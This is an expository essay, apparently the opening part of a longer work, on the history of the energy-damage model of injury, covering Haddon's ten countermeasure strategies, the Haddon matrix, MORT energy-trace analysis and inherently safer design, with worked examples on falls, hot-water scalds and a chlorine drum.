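# The energy-damage model of injury, Haddon's ten countermeasure strategies, and their use for limiting harm from AI

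## Injury as a transfer of energy, 1942 to 1961

The energy-damage model holds that injury or damage occurs when energy reaches a person or structure in amounts, or at rates, that the person or structure cannot withstand. It treats a fall, a scald and an electric shock as transfers of mechanical, thermal and electrical energy. Researchers in the United States developed the model between 1942 and 1961. William Haddon, a physician who later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, then used it to derive ten strategies for reducing damage, ranging from never creating the hazard to repairing the damage it has done. Some of these strategies limit the severity of an accident whatever its cause, so they may help limit harm from AI systems, whose failures are hard to foresee.

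Before the 1940s, people usually blamed accidents on fate, bad luck or carelessness. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, complained that injury had attracted more folklore and less competent science than any other serious problem in medicine, and they linked most of the folklore to the word "accident". Armstrong (1949), in *Accident Prevention*, put accidental deaths in the United States at about 100,000 a year and wrote that people had accepted them as more or less inevitable. According to Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, researchers who did look for causes looked almost entirely for the failings of the people involved. Those failings can show who was to blame, but they cannot explain why, of two people who make the same mistake, one dies and the other survives.

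### De Haven's falls

In 1917, Hugh De Haven, a volunteer in the Canadian Royal Flying Corps, was the only survivor of a mid-air collision between two training aircraft. At the time, people commonly believed that only luck let anyone survive an air crash, as Ramsey (2015) recounts in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*. De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other airmen, and came to think that engineers could have removed many of the things that killed them. He returned to the problem in the 1930s, after a career as an inventor. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived falls from great heights.

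His 1942 paper, *Mechanical Analysis of Survival in Falls*, worked out the forces in eight such cases, most of them drops of between 50 and 150 feet. The best evidence of those forces was often a dent in whatever the person had hit. Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* reprints a *Newsweek* summary of the cases from that August. One woman fell 55 feet and landed on her side and back in packed garden soil at 37 miles an hour. She left a hollow four inches deep and got up unhurt. Another fell 74 feet, face down, onto an iron bar and a skylight. She bent the bar by 13 inches and had cuts on her forehead and sore ribs. A third fell seventeen floors onto a metal ventilator box and crushed it by 18 inches. She sat up and demanded to go back to her room, though she had broken both arms and a leg.

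De Haven noticed that in every case the blow had spread over a large area of the body, and the body had stopped quickly but not abruptly. He estimated the force on the woman who hit the ventilator at more than 200 times gravity. A person who slips on a pavement and cracks their skull may experience a force of more than 300 times gravity. He concluded that the body can tolerate about 200 times gravity for brief intervals if the force acts across its long axis, and that designers of aircraft and cars could therefore do a great deal to make crashes survivable. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader quotes this conclusion in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*.

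De Haven's eight cases were all survivors, so they show what a body can live through but not how often it does. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a 2011 case report, cites a study of 287 people who had fallen, in which nobody who fell eight storeys or more lived. The larger follow-up to De Haven's work, *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (Snyder, 1963), has the same limitation, since its 137 case histories, with falls of up to 275 feet, are also all of survivors. But De Haven's argument rests only on the weaker claim that the outcome depends heavily on how the body stops, because that is the part a designer can change.

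The chief medical examiner of New York raised a different objection in 1941, arguing that no two humans are alike and that nobody could generalise about injury patterns. De Haven responded by gathering more data. He directed the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell's medical college from 1942 to 1954, and its investigators used a standard report form to code and compare large numbers of crashes.

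### Gordon, Gibson and the search for the cause

After De Haven explained how one kind of injury happens, John Gordon offered a way to study injuries in whole populations. His 1949 paper, *The Epidemiology of Accidents*, applied the scheme that epidemiologists already used for infections. The scheme has three parts: the host, who falls ill; the agent, which makes the host ill; and the environment in which the two meet. Gordon compared a graph of deaths from a typhoid outbreak among circus performers with one of deaths from a nightclub fire, and both showed the same sharp early cluster (Hulme and Finch, 2015, *From monocausality to systems thinking*). Injuries also vary by season, over the long term, and between town and country. If injuries follow patterns as diseases do, prevention can work on the agent and the environment as well as on the careless host.

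Gordon misidentified the agents of injury as things such as a glass-panelled door or a loose board in a house, and compared the board to the germ in an infection. Haddon later showed why this comparison fails. In epidemiology, an agent is something without which the specific damage cannot occur. Nobody gets typhoid without the typhoid bacterium, but people break their hips every day without a loose board. The board is more like the mosquito in malaria, which carries the parasite that causes the disease. In another 1949 paper, B. G. King listed nearly all the true agents of injury as "stresses", but mixed them with ageing and poor nutrition, which only make a person easier to hurt.

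James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, separated them in 1961. In the passage that Haddon quotes, Gibson began from the senses. Energy flows around every living thing all the time; some ranges of it stimulate the eye or the ear, some make the body adjust, and some injure. From this he concluded: "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." The best way to classify the sources of injury was therefore by the form of energy, and he listed five:

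- mechanical energy, which does the damage in falls, in crashes and in most injuries from weapons;
- thermal energy, as in burns and scalds;
- electrical energy, as in electrocution;
- radiant energy, as in radiation damage;
- chemical energy, as in burns from corrosive substances.

The *harmful agent* is the thing that does the damage, such as energy, a poison or a germ. The *target* is the person, structure or system that it can damage. The *injury threshold* is the amount or rate of energy above which a given target suffers damage.

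Gibson's "only" was too strong. Three months later Haddon, who had not heard or read Gibson's paper, reached nearly the same view but added cases in which no damaging energy arrives from outside. Water in the lungs, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure by interfering with the body's own use of energy, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat. Later definitions include both kinds of injury. *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014) describes injury as an acute exposure to energy beyond what the body tolerates, or as the result of lacking something vital, as in drowning or strangulation. The amended model is less elegant than Gibson's, but it shows that a model of injury can keep the idea of a threshold without requiring the harmful agent to be energy.

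### Why the amount of energy does not settle the harm

A 2014 case report, *35 m Vertical Free Fall*, describes a patient who fell about thirteen storeys and landed at 26.2 metres per second with some 24,000 joules of kinetic energy. That is sixteen times the 1,500-joule threshold for a high-energy hazard in recent workplace research. The patient went through the roof of a toilet container, which was made of a thin steel sheet over ten centimetres of foam and a layer of chipboard. Hitting concrete with the same energy would almost certainly have been fatal, but this patient, who needed resuscitation, left for rehabilitation after 21 days.

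The physics is short. A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries kinetic energy of ½*mv*². To stop it, a force *F* must act over some distance *d*, and *F* × *d* must equal that energy. Dividing by the mass gives the average deceleration:

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

Doubling the stopping distance halves the force. Doubling the speed quadruples it.

John Paul Stapp, an Air Force flight surgeon, tested this on himself. On 10 December 1954, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, he rode a rocket sled to 632 miles an hour, or about 282 metres per second, and a water brake stopped it in 1.4 seconds. Dividing the speed by the time gives an average deceleration of about 202 metres per second squared, or 20.6 times gravity (20.6 *g*). At a steady rate of braking, the sled would have taken about 198 metres to stop. Stopping in a tenth of that distance would have shed the same energy with ten times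 the average force.

The table applies the formula to Stapp's run and to some of De Haven's material. The fourth row is based on De Haven's remark, quoted by Nader, that hitting a surface at 50 miles an hour, if the surface dents by five or six inches, puts less force on the head than slipping on ice. The last row assumes that a head drops five feet onto pavement and stops within a fifth of an inch.

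| Stop | Speed | Stopping distance | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapp's sled | 632 mph | 198 m | 21 *g* |
| Same speed, a tenth of the distance | 632 mph | 20 m | about 200 *g* |
| Fall of 55 feet into garden soil | 37 mph | 10 cm | about 140 *g* |
| Head against a surface that dents | 50 mph | 14 cm | about 180 *g* |
| Head against pavement | 12 mph | 5 mm | about 300 *g* |

Stapp's stop lasted the longest of the impacts in the table and involved the most energy. If he weighed 75 kilograms, he lost about three million joules, more than a hundred times the energy of the 35-metre fall. According to Kenney's *60 years later*, he had bruises, blisters and temporary blindness, but no permanent injury.

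These are averages, and the peaks were higher. Accounts also disagree about how long Stapp took to stop. Hall (2017), in *Early Human Factors Studies for Spaceflight at the Aeromedical Field Laboratory*, gives 1.1 seconds, which implies an average of 26 *g*, and reports a sustained load of 25 *g* with a momentary peak of 46.2 *g*. Either way, the force stayed far below De Haven's 200 *g*. Baker and Haddon thought the run confirmed De Haven's work and suggested that most fatal injuries are preventable. One fit officer in a very good harness is weak evidence for the second conclusion. *Human Tolerance to Rapidly Applied Accelerations*, a NASA survey of such experiments, found that adequate restraint of the torso and limbs mattered more than any other variable.

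Injury also depends on how long the force lasts. The NASA history chapter *Multiple G* records that Captain Eli Beeding took 83 *g* for 0.04 seconds in 1958 and recovered from shock and minor injuries. Five chimpanzees on a Navy centrifuge were exposed to 40 *g* for a minute and had internal injuries and heart malfunctions. Allowing for the difference in species, a body seems able to bear less force the longer it lasts, so an injury threshold looks more like a curve than a single number.

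Area of contact also affects injury, because what tissue has to resist is force per unit of area. A thumb can press hard on the flat head of a drawing pin without harm, but the same push on the point draws blood. De Haven saw this effect in his survivors too, most of whom had landed flat or sitting, which spread the force over more of the body.

Whether a transfer of energy causes injury also depends on the strength of the body receiving it. Haddon gives haemophilia, brittle bones and scurvy as conditions that lower the injury threshold, so that even a minor knock can do serious damage. An energy limit set for healthy adults will therefore be too high for some people.

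### Limiting the harm or making it rarer

If injury depends on how energy reaches the target, there are two ways to make a hazard safer. *Likelihood reduction* makes a harmful event rarer without limiting how bad it can be. *Consequence bounding* limits how much harm an event can do, whatever its cause.

In driving, good brakes, good headlights and sobriety are forms of likelihood reduction. They can prevent many crashes. Baker and Haddon cite studies in which half to three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused their own fatal crashes had been drinking. But being sober does not reduce the force of the impact if a driver does hit a wall at 60 miles an hour.

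Suppose that a car cannot go faster than 30 miles an hour, that its front end crushes by two feet, and that the driver wears a belt and slows down with the car. By the formula, the average deceleration against a solid wall cannot exceed about 15 *g*. At 60 miles an hour, with the same two feet of crush, it would be about 60 *g*. The 15 *g* limit holds even if the driver is drunk or asleep, the brakes have failed, or the crash has a cause that nobody has thought of. The drawback is that everyone has to drive slowly all the time, including people who would never have crashed.

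Most real measures limit harm less strictly. Baker and Haddon point out that airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives whether a crash begins with an intoxicated, inexperienced or suicidal driver, a blowout or an icy road. A fast enough impact will still defeat both devices. Baker and Haddon conclude that the importance of a cause should not decide where the effort goes. Guardrails may be the better purchase even if drinking starts a large share of fatal crashes.

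Haddon also argued that injuries can be prevented without knowing why accidents happen. Guards on machines and insulation on wires, for example, prevent injuries even when nobody knows why people keep touching the machines and wires. Reducing the likelihood of accidents does require this knowledge, because a measure that removes one cause does nothing about the others.

On average, halving the number of crashes reduces total harm by the same amount as halving the harm in each crash. But only the second approach reduces the harm in the worst possible crash, which matters more the worse that crash could be.

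A bound also depends on describing the event correctly. The figure of 15 *g* applies to a car hitting a wall. If the slow car instead hits a heavy oncoming truck, the truck may barely slow down while the car is thrown backwards, and the car's velocity can change by far more than 30 miles an hour. The speed limit still bounds the car's own energy, but it does not cover the energy of the truck.

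## Haddon's ten strategies, 1963 to 1980

Gibson classified injuries by the form of energy that causes them, but he did not work out where someone could interrupt the transfer. Haddon spent much of the next two decades on that problem. He began with whatever carries the harmful agent to the body, and in work from 1963 onwards he described these carriers with the words "vehicle" and "vector", borrowed from the study of infections. A power line is a vehicle of electricity, a hot rivet is a vehicle of heat, and a bottle of poison is a vehicle of its contents. Vectors are living carriers, such as poisonous plants, or animals that tear and crush. Distinguishing the carrier from the energy is useful because many protective measures, such as insulating a wire, act on the carrier.

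Haddon proposed the term "negative agents" for missing necessities that cause injury, such as heat in frostbite. He counted water as the harmful agent in drowning, although the victim dies from lack of oxygen. Treating water as the agent makes it easier to think of ways to prevent drowning, such as fencing off a pool.

Haddon thought people overlooked most of the chances to prevent injuries because injuries happen so fast. If a crash took weeks to unfold, as smallpox does, the ways to reduce its harm would have become obvious long ago. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made slow-motion films of crashes, and first-time viewers commonly said they had never understood what happened in a crash. In slow motion, an injury can be seen as a series of steps. Energy builds up, escapes from its source, travels and reaches somebody, and the damage then spreads or heals. Someone could intervene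 at any step.

### The list

Haddon began his list of strategies in 1962. It reached its mature form in 1970 in a short essay, "On the Escape of Tigers", first printed in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *Technology Review*. Keeping tigers from escaping was one of his examples of preventing a release of energy. In *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, Haddon (1973) set out the ten again in what he called a logical sequence. In the journal version, he also worked through four cases: broken thigh bones among the elderly, heat damage to children and others, drownings, and damage by a mob to the White House.

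In Haddon's 1973 paper, the first strategy was to prevent the "marshalling" of the energy. The commentary *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) quotes this phrase. By 1980 Haddon had replaced "energy" with "hazard" so that the list would also cover germs, poisons and other dangers. The version below follows the 1980 order and gives one of his own examples for each strategy.

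1. Prevent the creation of the hazard. There is then no energy to transfer. Haddon's example is to stop producing plutonium.
2. Reduce the amount of the hazard. The source holds less energy, so less can reach the target. Haddon's example is to make vehicles go more slowly.
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists. The energy stays in its source at full strength, as when bolts or timbers hold up the roof of a mine.
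4. Change the rate at which the hazard leaves its source, or the area over which it spreads. The same energy then arrives more slowly or less densely. Brakes take several seconds to remove energy that a crash would remove in a fraction of a second.
5. Separate the hazard and the target in space or time. The energy escapes, but the target is elsewhere. Haddon's example is the evacuation of the Bikini islanders before nuclear tests.
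6. Put a material barrier between the hazard and the target. The barrier blocks, absorbs or deflects the energy, as a containment structure does.
7. Change the relevant basic qualities of the hazard. The hazard may be as large as before, but its shape, stiffness or chemistry does less damage. A roadside pole that breaks away when a car hits it is one example.
8. Make the target more resistant. This raises the injury threshold, as when engineers strengthen a building against earthquakes.
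9. Begin to counter the damage already done. This keeps the damage from growing, as when rescuers free trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate the target. This restores what the damage took away, as when a town rebuilds after a fire.

Haddon claimed that these ten strategies cover every measure, actual or theoretical, for reducing damage from hazards in the environment. This is hard to test because almost any measure could fit a category as wide as "relevant basic qualities". The categories also overlap. In *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005) had engineering students find examples of the first nine strategies in the handling of heavy goods. Ventilation that keeps gas below a flammable concentration while forklift batteries recharge appears under two strategies, preventing the creation of a hazard and preventing its release.

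Jensen and colleagues also found that Haddon's list has no strategy for getting people to follow safety rules. If a worker handling heavy metal parts ignores a rule to wear steel-toed boots, they would call that the failure of an existing safeguard, and they thought Haddon would agree. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, later proposed a list of nine strategies, including a separate one for helping people to perform safely. The list merges reducing the amount of a hazard with changing its qualities, and treats distance and most barriers as a single strategy of separation.

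These overlaps matter less in a checklist than they would in a scientific classification. Haddon described the list as an aid to thinking and teaching that could not settle what to do in a particular case. Runyan and Baker see its main value in the options it forces people to consider. For example, anyone writing an answer beside "prevent the creation of the hazard" has to ask whether a dangerous toy or a certain type of handgun needs to be on sale at all.

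### Hot water from the tap

Household hot water shows how the strategies differ when they all apply to the same hazard. Whether water scalds depends on its temperature and how long it touches the skin. The usual figures for adult skin come from experiments on pigs and human volunteers that Alan Moritz and F. C. Henriques published in 1947.

| Water temperature | Approximate time to a deep burn |
|---|---|
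| 66°C (150°F) | 2 seconds |
| 60°C (140°F) | 5 seconds |
| 54°C (130°F) | 30 seconds |
| 49°C (120°F) | 5 to 10 minutes |

Children have thinner skin and burn sooner. A deep burn takes at least sixty times as long at 49°C as at 60°C. Over this range, the time roughly doubles with every two degrees of cooling.

A household can avoid creating the hazard by fitting only a cold tap at the basin a small child uses. It can reduce the amount of heat by turning the water heater down from 60°C to 49°C. A childproof tap handle prevents release, and a narrow outlet slows the flow. Parents can separate the child from the water in time, by filling and testing the bath before the child comes into the room, or in space, by putting the taps out of reach. Rubber gloves for washing dishes and insulation around a hot pipe are material barriers.

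Two of the strategies add little to scald prevention. Hot water burns people because of its temperature, so changing its basic qualities means reducing its heat, which supports Jensen's decision to merge those two strategies. No practical treatment makes skin much harder to scald. Haddon suggested giving salt to workers in hot conditions, which helps with heat stress but not burns.

Once the water has reached the child, a parent can begin to counter the damage by lifting the child out, removing wet clothes and running cool water over the burn. Cooling helps because heat keeps moving into the deeper layers of skin after contact ends. Repair comes later, through skin grafts and physiotherapy.

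Unlike most of these measures, turning down the heater requires little of anyone at the time. Suppose a two-year-old in the bath turns on the hot tap, and a parent in the next room takes fifteen seconds to hear the scream and get there. Water at 60°C causes a deep burn in a third of that time. At 49°C, the parent arrives minutes before a deep burn would occur. The same is true if the parent takes a full minute, if an older brother turned the tap, or if the parent ran the bath and forgot to test it. Nobody has to predict which of these will happen, because the heater cannot supply water hot enough to cause a deep burn in seconds.

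The limit does not prevent every scald. A child who cannot climb out, or an adult who has collapsed in the shower, can still get a deep burn from ten minutes in water at 49°C. The limit also has no effect on scalds from kettles. The thermostat may fail, or a tenant who wants hotter showers may turn it up.

Storing water at a lower temperature also creates a risk, because the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease multiply in warm water. Health authorities commonly advise storing hot water at 60°C. Plumbers can control the bacteria and still reduce the risk of scalds by keeping the tank at 60°C and fitting a valve that mixes in cold water before the tap. This protects the bather nearly as well as a cooler tank, but if the valve sticks in the wrong position, water at 60°C comes out.

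### Which strategies limit the harm

Safety professionals also distinguish likelihood from consequences, as in the Safety Institute of Australia's *Control* (2012), a chapter of a reference text. Jensen adds a third component, the level of exposure, for hazards that damage health over time. Haddon did not sort his ten strategies this way, but one can do so by asking how bad the event could be if everything else went wrong.

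| Strategy | Main effect | Where the sorting is disputable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent creation | Bounds the harm at zero | A substitute may bring its own hazard |
| 2. Reduce the amount | Bounds the harm | The limit may depend on a device or a rule |
| 3. Prevent release | Lowers likelihood | A container that leaks slowly may also limit harm |
| 4. Change rate or spread | Bounds the harm | Some measures must act at the right moment |
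| 5. Separate in space or time | Lowers likelihood | A great enough distance bounds the harm |
| 6. Material barrier | Bounds the harm, up to the barrier's strength | Some barriers only make contact rarer |
| 7. Change basic qualities | Bounds the harm | Often hard to tell from reducing the amount |
| 8. Make the target resistant | Bounds the harm, up to a higher threshold | A large enough dose still does full damage |
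| 9. Counter the damage | Acts after damage has begun | Quick action also limits the final harm |
| 10. Repair | Acts after damage has begun | Some damage is beyond repair |

Preventing release is the clearest case of lowering the likelihood of harm without lowering its severity. Bolting a mine roof makes a fall less likely, but the roof's whole weight still comes down if the bolts fail. Similarly, a childproof tap on a tank at 60°C makes a scald less likely, but the water is just as hot if a child works out how to open it.

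Reducing the amount works differently, but not every measure given that label sets a physical limit. A small tank cannot release more water than it holds, whatever breaks, but a large tank with a thermostat stays within its limit only while the thermostat works. Under "preventing the creation of a hazard", Jensen and colleagues list a policy of giving forklift keys only to qualified drivers, which is even further from a physical limit. The policy makes collisions rarer but no milder, because it does not change the forklift's weight or top speed.

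Even removing a hazard completely may not bound the total harm. The same tables include a recommendation to replace diesel forklifts with battery-powered ones, which eliminates the carbon monoxide from their engines, and a warning that recharging the batteries releases flammable gas. The replacement limits harm from the engines' carbon monoxide to zero, but the fire risk from the gas still has to be managed.

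Brakes are hard to assign to a single strategy. They belong under changing the rate of release because they remove a car's energy gradually, but they also prevent some crashes and make others less severe by lowering the speed of impact. These benefits depend on the driver braking and the brakes working, whereas a soft roadside barrier reduces the force of an impact without the driver having to do anything.

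Separation depends on how far the harmful agent can travel. Pedestrian crossings keep people and cars apart most of the time, but someone who steps out at the wrong moment can be hit by a car at full speed. Distance can limit the harm if the energy fades as it travels, but Haddon's example of Bikini shows how that limit can fail. In March 1954, the Castle Bravo test there exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected, and its fallout reached people on Rongelap, an atoll roughly 100 miles away. The distance had seemed safe only because the designers had underestimated the bomb's energy.

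Haddon's examples of material barriers also work differently from one another. A containment structure limits how much of a harmful agent escapes. A childproof lid makes a child less likely to open a bottle of pills, but a child who opens it can still swallow them all. Putting fewer pills in the bottle would limit the dose even if the lid were off.

Like consequence bounding, rescue and repair reduce the final harm whatever started the event. Cool water, for example, can keep a burn from getting deeper. But rescue and repair cannot set a limit in advance on damage that is immediate and permanent, such as instant death.

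### Choosing between measures

Haddon proposed two rules for choosing among the strategies. He did not think people should just use the first one on the list that applied.

The first is to prefer passive measures. In the early 1960s, Haddon began to call a measure *passive* if it protects people without any action by them, and *active* if they have to do something. Baker and Haddon give the example of a city that can either purify its water supply or tell every household to boil its own water. Protection against electric shock is almost entirely passive. It relies on insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and wires placed out of reach, and very little on teaching people to be careful. Runyan and Baker note that most of the ten strategies lead to passive changes in people's surroundings, which work regardless of what each person knows or remembers.

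The two terms mark the ends of a scale, and hot water again shows the range. A heater that leaves the factory with its maximum fixed at 49°C requires nothing of the household. A heater with an adjustable thermostat requires one action. Testing the bath by hand requires an action every time. A parent who bathes a child nightly for five years has to remember about 1,800 times. If the parent forgets once in a thousand baths, the chance of forgetting at least once is

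1 − 0.999^1,825 ≈ 0.84

or about 84 per cent. Most lapses would do no harm, because the water would usually be cool enough anyway. But advice to parents has to succeed again and again, whereas the setting on the heater has to be right once and stay right.

Haddon wrote that public health agencies had consistently found passive measures much more effective than active ones, but he did not support this claim there with a comparison of the two. The Safety Institute of Australia argues for combining them, pointing out that airbags killed children in the United States but not in Australia, where nearly everyone wore a seat belt and the airbags inflated less forcefully. Preferring passive measures also shifts costs and duties from individuals to companies. American carmakers resisted this shift for more than a decade, arguing that occupants were responsible for protecting themselves.

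A measure can be passive, meaning that it works without anyone having to act, and still not limit how severe an injury can be. A tap that is too stiff for a toddler to turn is passive, but it only makes scalds rarer. Rubber gloves limit how much heat reaches the hands, but only if someone puts them on. A designer therefore has to ask separately whether a measure needs somebody to act and whether it limits the damage when other measures fail. A water heater that cannot exceed 49°C works without anyone acting and limits how badly the water can scald.

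The second rule is to choose measures by how much they reduce losses, regardless of how important a cause each one addresses. Baker and Haddon also apply this rule to spending. They reject the saying that a measure is worth it "if it saves just one life", because the same money might save more lives elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows why the main cause of an accident may be the wrong place to start. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on be the number of scalds a year from each known cause, let *u* be the number from causes that nobody has listed, and let *h* be the average harm from a scald. The total harm is

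*H* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *u*) × *h*

A campaign against one cause lowers one of the *f* terms. A limit on temperature lowers *h*, which multiplies all of them, including *u*.

Suppose a town has 100 scalds a year. Toddlers turning on taps cause 50, parents running baths too hot cause 30, and 20 have no recorded cause. Halving the number of toddlers who reach the taps would prevent 25 scalds and remove a quarter of the harm. A limit on water temperature that reduced the average harm per scald by 60 per cent would remove 60 per cent of the total, including the same share of the harm from the 20 unexplained scalds. The limit would be the better measure, even though toddlers turning on taps would still be the leading cause.

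The figures are invented, and the calculation is too simple because it assumes that the limit works equally well for every cause. If broken thermostats caused some of the unexplained scalds, the limit would not prevent those. A town would also need to know what each measure cost.

Haddon gave examples of protecting people without fully knowing the causes of harm. Pasteurising milk prevents disease even if nobody knows which germs would otherwise have reached the public. Moving people away from a fire at a chemical plant protects them even if nobody knows which poisons are in the smoke. Both measures still depend on knowing what kind of harmful agent to expect. Pasteurising works because heat kills the germs that matter, but it would not remove lead from the milk. The evacuation works if officials know where the smoke is going.

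The temperature limit on the water heater rests on the same assumption. It protects against scalds from the tap however they begin, because they all require hot water. It would not stop a child from drowning in the bath or prevent a shock if faulty wiring electrified the tap. Choosing countermeasures by their effect on losses can therefore protect people from causes nobody has thought of, provided that somebody has correctly identified the harmful agent and how it reaches them.

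### The phase matrix

Haddon also developed a grid for planning measures against injury, now known as the Haddon matrix. He presented it in *Logical framework categorizing highway safety phenomena and activity* (1971), a paper given at a traffic engineering meeting in Rotterdam in September 1970. The rows are the periods before, during and after the event, and the columns are the people involved, the vehicle or vector that carries the harmful agent, and the surroundings. *A life course approach to injury prevention* explains that the columns come from Gordon's scheme of host, agent and environment, to which Haddon added time.

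To show how it works, Haddon filled in the grid for an industrial machine that might catch a worker's hand:

| Phase | People | Machine | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Increase workers' ability to avoid injury | Shield moving parts | Provide better supervision |
| During | Do not hire people with low injury thresholds | Shut off automatically if the machine catches a worker | Give others an alarm to raise |
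| After | Teach workers how to respond when hurt | Provide an emergency release for a trapped hand | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

Another row records the results, such as injured people and damaged equipment, and their costs. A planner can use the cells to see where money has gone, what research is missing and which measures would most reduce those losses. Like any entry in the grid, the advice about hiring is an option to weigh, and an employer may have good reason to reject it. Researchers still use the matrix for this kind of planning. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children*, for example, arranges measures against childhood injury in one.

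The matrix classifies measures by when they act and whether they act on people, equipment or surroundings, while the list classifies them by how they interfere with the harmful agent. The matrix therefore has an obvious place for training and supervision, which the ten strategies largely lack. But it does not separate measures that put a limit on harm from measures that make accidents rarer. In Haddon's example, the shield and the better supervision are both in the top row, although the shield still covers the moving parts when no supervisor is present.

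## From a list of strategies to barrier analysis, 1973 to the present

Haddon's list is useful to someone who already knows what the hazard is, but it gives no method for finding the hazards in a refinery with hundreds of pipes and tanks, or for deciding what to ask first after an accident there. From the 1970s, engineers in the nuclear, oil and chemical industries wrote procedures for both tasks. During this work, the word "barrier", which in Haddon's list meant a material object between the hazard and the target, came to include training courses and rulebooks.

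### Tracing the energy

William Johnson had recently retired as general manager of the US National Safety Council when a federal agency that preceded the Department of Energy paid him to design an ideal safety programme. He produced the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, or MORT, a branching diagram of questions about an accident and the organisation in which it happened. According to the *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992), the tree has more than 1,500 basic items. Johnson's main 1973 text is 450 pages long. The manual condenses it to 42 pages of questions, according to the NRI Foundation, which publishes material on the method.

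In MORT, an accident is an unwanted transfer of energy that injures people or damages property because barriers or controls were missing or inadequate. The definition also covers harmful "environmental conditions", so it can include poisons. If the barriers fail but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, the event is an "incident". Investigators can therefore learn as much about the barriers from an incident as from an accident.

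The branch of the tree that deals with the accident itself contains a shorter procedure, *energy trace and barrier analysis*, which analysts also use on its own. It has five steps:

1. List every source of energy or other harmful agent, and how much of it there is.
2. Follow its path, including each point where one transfer sets off another.
3. Identify the targets along the path.
4. For each transfer, ask which barriers stood in the way, which should have, and why they did not hold.
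5. Ask what people did to limit the damage afterwards.

Suppose a small waterworks disinfects its water with chlorine, which it keeps as a liquid under pressure in a steel drum. The drum holds a tonne of chlorine and weighs 1.6 tonnes in all. A worker lifts it two metres with a hoist, the hoist's brake slips, and the drum lands on its valve. The trace might look like this:

| Transfer | Harmful agent | Target | Barriers to examine |
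|---|---|---|---|
| The drum falls | About 31,000 joules of mechanical energy | Anyone underneath | Hoist brake; a limit on lifting height; a fenced-off floor |
| The valve hits the floor | The same energy on a small area | The valve | A steel hood over the valve |
| Chlorine escapes | Up to a tonne of poison | The air in and around the building | A sealed room; a scrubber, which absorbs the gas |
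| People breathe it in | Chlorine in the air | Workers and neighbours | Masks; distance; evacuation |

Without the trace, an investigator would probably look no further than the brake or whoever maintained it. The trace also reveals the missing hood, which could have kept the chlorine in the drum no matter why the drum fell.

Real accidents give longer traces. In an exercise published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), a team applied the method to an industrial accident and found seven unwanted transfers and twelve barriers and controls. The team took only one of the seven transfers through the full MORT tree, as a sample. A complete analysis would have repeated the questions for every barrier, which is a lot of work for a single accident.

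Knox and Eicher have the analyst work on a paper copy of the tree, where every box starts as blue, meaning that more information is needed. The analyst marks a box red if the answer reveals a deficiency and green if it does not, and crosses out irrelevant boxes. Questions about the energy come first, then the barriers, then the people exposed, including whether they had any reason to be there and whether they could have got out of the way. The questions about damage control match Haddon's last two strategies, but also cover whether anyone acted to prevent a second accident, which he did not list separately. The manual counts a risk as accepted only if managers at the proper level analysed it and agreed to it, and treats a risk that nobody had thought of as an oversight.

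Knox and Eicher admit that judging whether a barrier was adequate is partly subjective. Johnson called the system "an assemblage of individual ideas with varying degrees of proof", in a passage that the NRI Foundation reproduces. He counted Haddon's idea of energy and barriers among the parts with scientific support, and said that others rested on common practice and strong conviction.

Johnson also wrote a list of strategies, and Jensen's *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* compares a 1975 version with Haddon's. Johnson listed barriers separately according to whether they were on the source, between the source and the target, or on the target. Haddon had put all of these under one strategy. But Johnson began with limiting the energy, and his list has no equivalent of Haddon's first strategy, preventing the creation of the hazard. Jensen considers this perhaps the most important difference between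 the two lists. It also points to a weakness in the procedure, because an analyst who starts by listing the energy sources in a plant can easily take them as given and ask only how good the barriers are.

### When a measure has to work

An energy trace shows where barriers could stand, but a designer also needs to know when each one has to work. According to the Safety Institute of Australia, the Australian risk engineer Derek Viner divided an accident into three time zones in 1991. In the *pre-conditions* zone, circumstances develop that make the event possible. The *occurrence* zone runs from the start of the event to its specific outcome. In the *consequence* zone, damage begins, somebody detects it, and it continues until the situation recovers or at least stabilises.

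At the waterworks, the pre-conditions might develop over years, as the brake wears down and nobody orders a hood for the valve. The drum then falls two metres in about two-thirds of a second. The consequences last for hours, since the chlorine keeps spreading and can fill the lungs with fluid some time after a person has breathed it. An inspector can find the worn brake in the first zone, and a rescuer can move people upwind in the third. The fall is too short for anyone to do anything useful, so only equipment already in place can help during it.

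The zones resemble the rows of Haddon's matrix and also help clarify when his strategies act. The Safety Institute of Australia places his first eight strategies before the event and the last two after it, with some overlap. This is correct for when the measures must be put in place, but some of them act later. A steel hood acts at the moment of impact, and a scrubber acts after the chlorine has escaped. If these measures fail, they fail during the event, when it is too late to replace them.

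### Inherently safer design

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe gave way at a chemical works at Flixborough in England. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. An energy trace would have led to the pipe, and better pipework would certainly have helped. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much cyclohexane to escape. Only a few per cent of it reacted on each pass, so the plant had to recirculate the rest and always held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure. Kletz, who gave a lecture on the subject called "What you don't have, can't leak", argued that chemists should look for reactions that needed a smaller stock.

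*Inherently safer design* means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding devices to control it. Engineers now usually summarise Kletz's approach as four principles: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Kletz called the first "intensification" and the third "attenuation". The table applies them to the waterworks and matches them with Haddon's strategies.

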